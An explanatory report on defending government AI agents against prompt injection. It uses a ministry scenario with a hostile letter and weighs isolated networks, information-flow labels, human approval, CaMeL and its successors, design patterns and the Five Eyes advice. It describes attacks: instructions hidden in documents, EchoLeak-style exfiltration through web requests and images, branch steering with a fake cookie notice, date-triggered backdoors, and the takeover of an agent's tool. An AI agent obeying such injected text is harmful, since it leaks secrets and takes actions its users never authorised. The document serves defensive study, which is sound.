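An agency that can't rely on a filter to catch every attack can limit what a successful attack reaches. Network wiring, access rules and ordinary programs enforce such limits whatever the model writes, so they don't depend on the model telling instructions from data, which the NCSC thinks models may never do reliably. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful effects. These restrictions also block legitimate work, because software that refuses an impostor's request will usually refuse the same request from the person being impersonated.

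### Isolated networks and separate systems

An isolated network has no connection to the internet. If the transport ministry ran its assistant on one, a stranger could not email it, and the model could not send a secret to an outside server by writing it into a web address. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed both an incoming email and an outgoing web request.

Staff still have to bring documents into an isolated system, so an instruction hidden in the port's letter can get in too. It can't send the ministry's secrets to the impostor, but it can distort a summary or make an agent delete a file. Isolation also doesn't stop a disloyal insider, remove text the model has memorised, or disable a backdoor triggered by a date.

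The ministry would lose much of what it bought the assistant for, because the assistant could not read the mailbox, send replies or search the web. Staff would also have to carry in each model update by hand. A one-way link, whose hardware lets data in but not out, would restore incoming mail, along with any hostile text in it, but someone would still have to carry the replies out.

A separate system for each clearance level keeps Secret files off the system that uncleared staff use, so no question they ask there can retrieve one. If each level also has its own fine-tuned model, uncleared staff cannot extract Secret text from the weights either. But separation by clearance doesn't enforce need-to-know among people at the same level, and users of the lowest system can still combine unclassified pieces into a classified conclusion.

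Using a separate assistant for each classification level most hinders work that spans levels. An official drafting an unclassified reply can't ask the assistant on the unclassified system whether a Secret report contradicts it. The ministry also has to host, update and test several systems instead of one. Dividing them further by need to know soon becomes impractical, since ten restricted projects allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different combinations of access.

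### Permissions that fall to those of the least trusted text

One system can serve people with different access if its software tracks where every piece of text came from. Computer scientists developed this method, called information-flow control, in the 1970s. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, apply it to agents. Each item carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Text that the model writes from several items is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who may read all of them may read it:

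readers(draft) = readers(letter) ∩ readers(note)

If only the official and the port manager may read the letter, and only the official and the finance director may read the internal note, then only the official may read a draft based on both.

Ordinary software checks these labels before each tool call. It allows a consequential action, such as deleting a file, only if the model chose that action before any untrusted text entered its context. It allows the agent to send text if the model chose to send it before that point, or if every recipient may read everything the text is based on. The agent loses most of its power to act once the model reads the impostor's letter, and the agent can't send the port manager a draft based on the note.

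The labels have to be right. When the software files the letter in the ministry's store, it must keep the "untrusted" label, or a later search will return the letter as a trusted ministry document. Labels also don't show whether a statement is true, so forged grant rules could still mislead an official who reads a summary of them.

The method rules out tasks where outside text should determine the next step. If the port manager asks to move a site visit to Thursday, an agent that has read the request is no longer allowed to change the calendar. In earlier tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, defences of this kind lowered task completion by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because it assumed an undefended agent could act without asking anyone. Many real products ask a person to approve risky actions.

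### Human approval and assistants without tools

With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that requested approval before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. When Kolluri and colleagues added labels, the software requested approval only for actions that broke a rule, and it needed about 32 approvals with no loss of completed tasks. They also built Prudentia, an agent that is given the rules in advance and plans around them. It finished 59% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 24% for the agent without labels.

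People who see too many approval requests start to approve them without reading, so each request is more useful when there are fewer. Prudentia can also prompt the official to vouch for a document once, instead of approving every action based on it. An email that lists ten jobs then needs one approval instead of ten. But the official vouches for the whole email, including any sentence in white type that they can't see.

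Approval stops an attack only if the reviewer can recognise it. Most officials would stop a message to a strange address, but they would probably miss data hidden in invisible characters, a trick that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. Approval also rules out unattended work and takes time. An official who reviews 120 requests a day at 30 seconds each spends an hour on them.

An assistant with no tools can only put text on the official's screen, so no injection can make it send, file or delete anything. If it also cannot search internal files, the only ones at risk are those the official pastes in and any the model memorised. The screen must show only plain text, because a display that fetches images can leak secrets, as it did in EchoLeak. The official can also leak a secret by copying a draft into an email without noticing that it states the ministry's highest sum.

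| Restriction | What it stops at the ministry | What it leaves | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Strangers' emails; secrets sent out over the internet | Hostile text in imported files; insiders; memorised text; backdoors | Answering outside mail; web searches; quick updates |
| Separate system for each clearance level | Secret files in answers to uncleared staff | Need-to-know breaches within a level; aggregation | Checking unclassified drafts against Secret files |
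| Permissions that fall to those of the least trusted text | Actions triggered by a hostile letter; drafts that carry the note to the port manager | False statements; wrong labels | Acting on a genuine request in a letter |
| Human approval | Actions that an attentive official can see are wrong | Hidden data; tired reviewers | Unattended and high-volume work |
| No tools | Any action by the assistant itself | Bad drafts that officials send | Searching, filing and sending |

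### How CaMeL separates planning from untrusted text

An agent can keep its powers after opening a letter if the part that chooses its actions never receives the letter's contents. Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system published in 2025, on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system divides the work. A privileged model receives only the official's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts particular facts. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores the facts as variables. The privileged model never receives the contents of those variables.

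Suppose the official asks the assistant to tell the port manager when the ministry will decide on the grant mentioned in the letter. The privileged model might write:

```
letter = read_letter("quay")
grant = extract(letter, "name of the grant")
date = find_decision_date(grant)
send_reply(port_manager, date)
```

Only the second line gives the letter to a model. If the impostor's hidden sentence takes over the quarantined model, that model might return a request for the highest sum instead of the name of a grant. The third line would then search for a grant with that text as its name and find nothing. No line opens the internal note, and the letter can't add a line that does, because the privileged model finished the program before anything opened the letter.

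This separation guarantees the program's control flow, meaning which tools run, in what order and under what conditions, but not the data that the tools receive. The impostor could still name a different grant and obtain the wrong date. CaMeL therefore tags each variable with its sources and permitted readers, and a short rule for each tool allows or refuses every call. If the program had combined the letter with the internal note, a rule could stop the interpreter from sending the result to the port manager.

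The guarantee applies only if the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover a disloyal official or a backdoor in the model that writes the program. A ministry with forty tools would also have to write and maintain rules for all of them. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one of its comparisons because CaMeL's rules were specific to another benchmark, and its interpreter could not be replaced by a generic model without losing the core of the defence.

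### Tasks completed with and without CaMeL

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49. Another 22 failed because the program didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger planning model might avoid some of these failures. In 17 cases, both CaMeL and the researchers' own extension of it blocked the program. They didn't run the same model without a defence, so the test doesn't show how many of the failures CaMeL caused.

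Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, did make that comparison, on 60 harder tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models below, and no attack succeeded either. The table compares agents without a defence and agents using DRIFT, a system that also plans in advance but can revise its plan:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Tasks completed, DRIFT | Attacks that succeeded, DRIFT |
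|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 20.6% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 11.9% | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 11.9% | 11.7% | 5.9% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks, and none of the attacks on it succeeded. The researchers designed every task so that the agent had to change its plan after reading something, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. CaMeL can't do this kind of work because it writes its whole program in advance. It may still be useful for office work, since the same researchers found that only six of the 97 AgentDojo tasks need a change of plan. The models and attacks are old, and the attack rates would probably be lower with current models, but a better model would not remove the limit on replanning.

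The ministry's own mix of work therefore matters more than either benchmark. The ministry could count how many of a month's requests involved steps that an official could have listed before opening the letter. CaMeL might handle many of those. For the rest, the official could read the letter and make a second request, which puts a person back into the task.

Progent, another system in the comparison, tries to give the agent only the permissions its current task needs. It kept successful attacks below 2% but completed only 3% to 25% of the tasks. With more than 30 tools to choose from, it assigned the wrong permissions, and the errors built up until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

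### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can miss a fault in the order of a program's steps. Nikolaou and colleagues, some of whom work at Norway's defence research institute, added a check that examines every path through the program before any tool runs. Their system can enforce rules such as "never disconnect a computer without approval" and "close every incident you open". It caught all seven unsafe programs they wrote for a security team's assistant, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result shows what the extra check adds, not how often CaMeL fails in practice.

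A ministry could use the same kind of rule to require that every letter either gets a reply or goes to an official. The check can't verify that the reply is correct, and it sometimes rejects safe programs because it has to allow for a loop repeating any number of times.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear there. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents.

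An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Many programs include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to a site of their choosing. They call this branch steering. The agent followed its approved program exactly, but acted on false information about the screen. A rule can check the recipient's address in an email system, but it can't check a click in the same way because a click has no fixed meaning. The researchers therefore expect defences to make branch steering less likely without ruling it out.

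### Simpler designs for the ministry's mail

Most routine mail can be handled without having the model write a program, as CaMeL does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, of which CaMeL's approach is the most elaborate. In the simplest, the action selector, the model turns a request into one action from a fixed list, such as "send the published grant rules" or "pass to an official", and never sees the result of that action. A hostile letter that controls the choice can only trigger an action already on the list.

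A second pattern fixes a list of steps before the agent reads any outside text. A third gives each document to its own isolated model, which may return only a yes, a no or a number. If the ministry wants to know how many letters ask about quay repairs, a hostile letter can change the count by at most one. A fourth deletes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer, so the request's wording can't influence the answer. The last pattern splits the work between a privileged and a quarantined model, as CaMeL also does.

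Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that fixing the steps in advance would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because untrusted mail should rarely decide what it does. Li and colleagues hold that most instructions in outside text are harmless and that many tasks depend on them. The ministry receives both kinds of mail. Answering a question about a decision date takes predictable steps, so a fixed plan suits it. The steps aren't predictable when someone writes "please send the survey and then call our engineer". The ministry can measure how much of its mail suits a fixed plan.

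None of the six patterns makes a drafted letter safe if the model drafting it has seen a secret. A quarantined model can't send mail, but a hostile letter can still make it slip the highest sum from the internal note into a draft that another part of the system sends. The ministry therefore has to keep the note away from that model as well.

### Least-privilege models

Least privilege is the old security principle of giving each user or program only the access its task needs. For agents, this means accounts with limited access, passwords that expire when a job ends, and no ability to extend their own permissions. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle inside the model by limiting which of its calculations a request can use.

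They replace a table of weights W with a sum of simpler tables, arranged in a fixed order, and use only the first g of them:

W(g) = T₁ + T₂ + … + T_g

A low g gives a weaker model, and the full sum approximately restores the original. The operator can change g for each request without storing several models. Further training keeps the model usable at low settings. The researchers report that they could suppress chosen abilities with limited damage to others.

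This method removes some of the calculations behind an ability, whereas a refusal leaves the ability intact for another prompt to bring out. Its safety depends on who or what sets g. If software chooses the setting by judging the request, an attacker can fool it with a request that looks innocent. The ministry could avoid this by fixing g for each job, but that would also weaken the model for honest users doing that job. The method also wouldn't protect the internal note, because even a weak model can copy a number from its context.

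### When a restriction moves work elsewhere

The official who told Vincent about working faster at home said GenAI.mil lacked two other features besides a link to an inbox. It had no programming access, so other software couldn't send it requests automatically, and the official could not build agents. These limits also make attacks harder. Without programming access, someone with a stolen password can't easily automate thousands of hostile requests, and an assistant that isn't an agent can't act on an injected instruction.

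Some evidence conflicts with the official's remark about agents. The War Department had counted hundreds of thousands of agents by May, and a photograph with the article shows sailors learning to build them in July. The official may have lacked access or meant agents that connect to outside software.

If a restriction drives staff to personal accounts, it can cause more leaks overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry's staff do a million tasks a year. An assistant linked to the inbox would leak a secret in ten of them, and removing the link would cut this to one. Personal accounts, where the ministry can't check permissions or block attachments, would leak a secret in 100 of every million tasks. The restriction would stop helping once about 9% of the work moved to personal accounts. The ministry might not notice, because it would see fewer leaks in its own logs.

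An agency can reduce the temptation by giving staff a restricted version of what they want. The ministry could let a quarantined model read the inbox and show summaries as plain text, without being able to send mail or open internal files. Officials would still save some time, and a hostile email could do little more than produce a misleading summary.

### The dispute over acceptable risk

Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published joint advice on AI agents in May 2026. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access. One of the six agencies is the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

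The agencies' best argument is that one failure can spread far. They describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs show only a trusted agent doing its job, so nobody investigates. The agencies add that methods for testing agents are still immature. Until those methods improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and the ability to undo actions ahead of efficiency.

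The Department of War (2026) put speed first in the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy calls for the newest models to reach the military within 30 days of public release, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Two of its seven leading projects develop agents. One of these is for battle management, up to and including strikes, which is sensitive, high-risk work by any ordinary standard.

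Delaying the adoption of AI models can also harm people, if a rival's forces plan faster or an analyst misses a warning among unread reports. Older models can also be less secure. Claude Fable 5, for example, resisted prompt injections less well than its successor. A department that takes a year to approve each model would keep using models with weaknesses that the supplier has already fixed in newer ones. People also learn where a tool fails by using it, and a slow official system may drive them to personal accounts.

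But a fast update leaves less time to find new flaws. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil only after "months of security testing", so practice has been more cautious than the 30-day target. Hegseth's comparison also concerns imperfect alignment, which covers a model's own failings better than it covers an enemy who exploits them. If the reason for haste is a race with a rival, an insecure agent may help the rival, because getting a plan an hour sooner is of little use to a commander if the enemy has read it.

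Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose an agent saves ten minutes on each of a million tasks, or about 167,000 hours, and leaks one document. The time saved is well worth the leak of a draft about car parking, but far from worth the leak of informants' names. Neither the strategy nor the Five Eyes advice sets a figure for acceptable loss.

The Five Eyes rule is a sensible default for an agency that can't say what its agent could reach, but it would be too crude as a permanent rule because a task's sensitivity is a poor guide to its danger. An agent that counts Secret fault reports and shows a cleared engineer the total has few ways to leak anything, while one that books meeting rooms through an administrator's account could do great harm. Elsewhere in the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat an agent's permissions as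 determining the level of risk. The Pentagon's board could waive the advice, which is not law, but not the security policy that Congress ordered in section 1512.

### Narrow uses that can be made safe

An agency can make some uses safe against a particular attack, as differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one training record. The following would hold even if a hostile letter completely controlled the model that read it, provided the surrounding software works and the permissions are right:

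- **Sorting mail.** A quarantined model returns one of eight department names. A hostile letter can end up in the wrong department, but it can't make the model send anything out.
- **Answering from published rules.** The assistant has only public documents in its context and uses a model that never trained on the ministry's files. No wording can extract the internal note, because the answer can't depend on it (the condition called noninterference).
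- **Sending standard replies.** The model picks from approved letters, and the software takes the address from the ministry's own directory. An injection can cause the wrong standard letter, but can't add a secret to it or redirect it to a stranger.
- **Searching for cleared staff.** Software checks permissions before the search and displays the result as plain text. The official can't receive a document above their clearance, although a hostile file may distort the summary.

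Each of these is safe only against the attack named. The model still has to sort mail correctly and choose the right letter. A backdoor could make it fail at either task on a chosen day, though it would not give the model any new permissions.

No design offers the same assurance for an assistant that negotiates with the port using the ministry's highest sum, or for an agent that carries out any reasonable request in an outsider's email. Each job requires a secret or untrusted text to influence what the assistant does. The ministry could automate the reply about the decision date and leave the negotiation to an official who has read the note.
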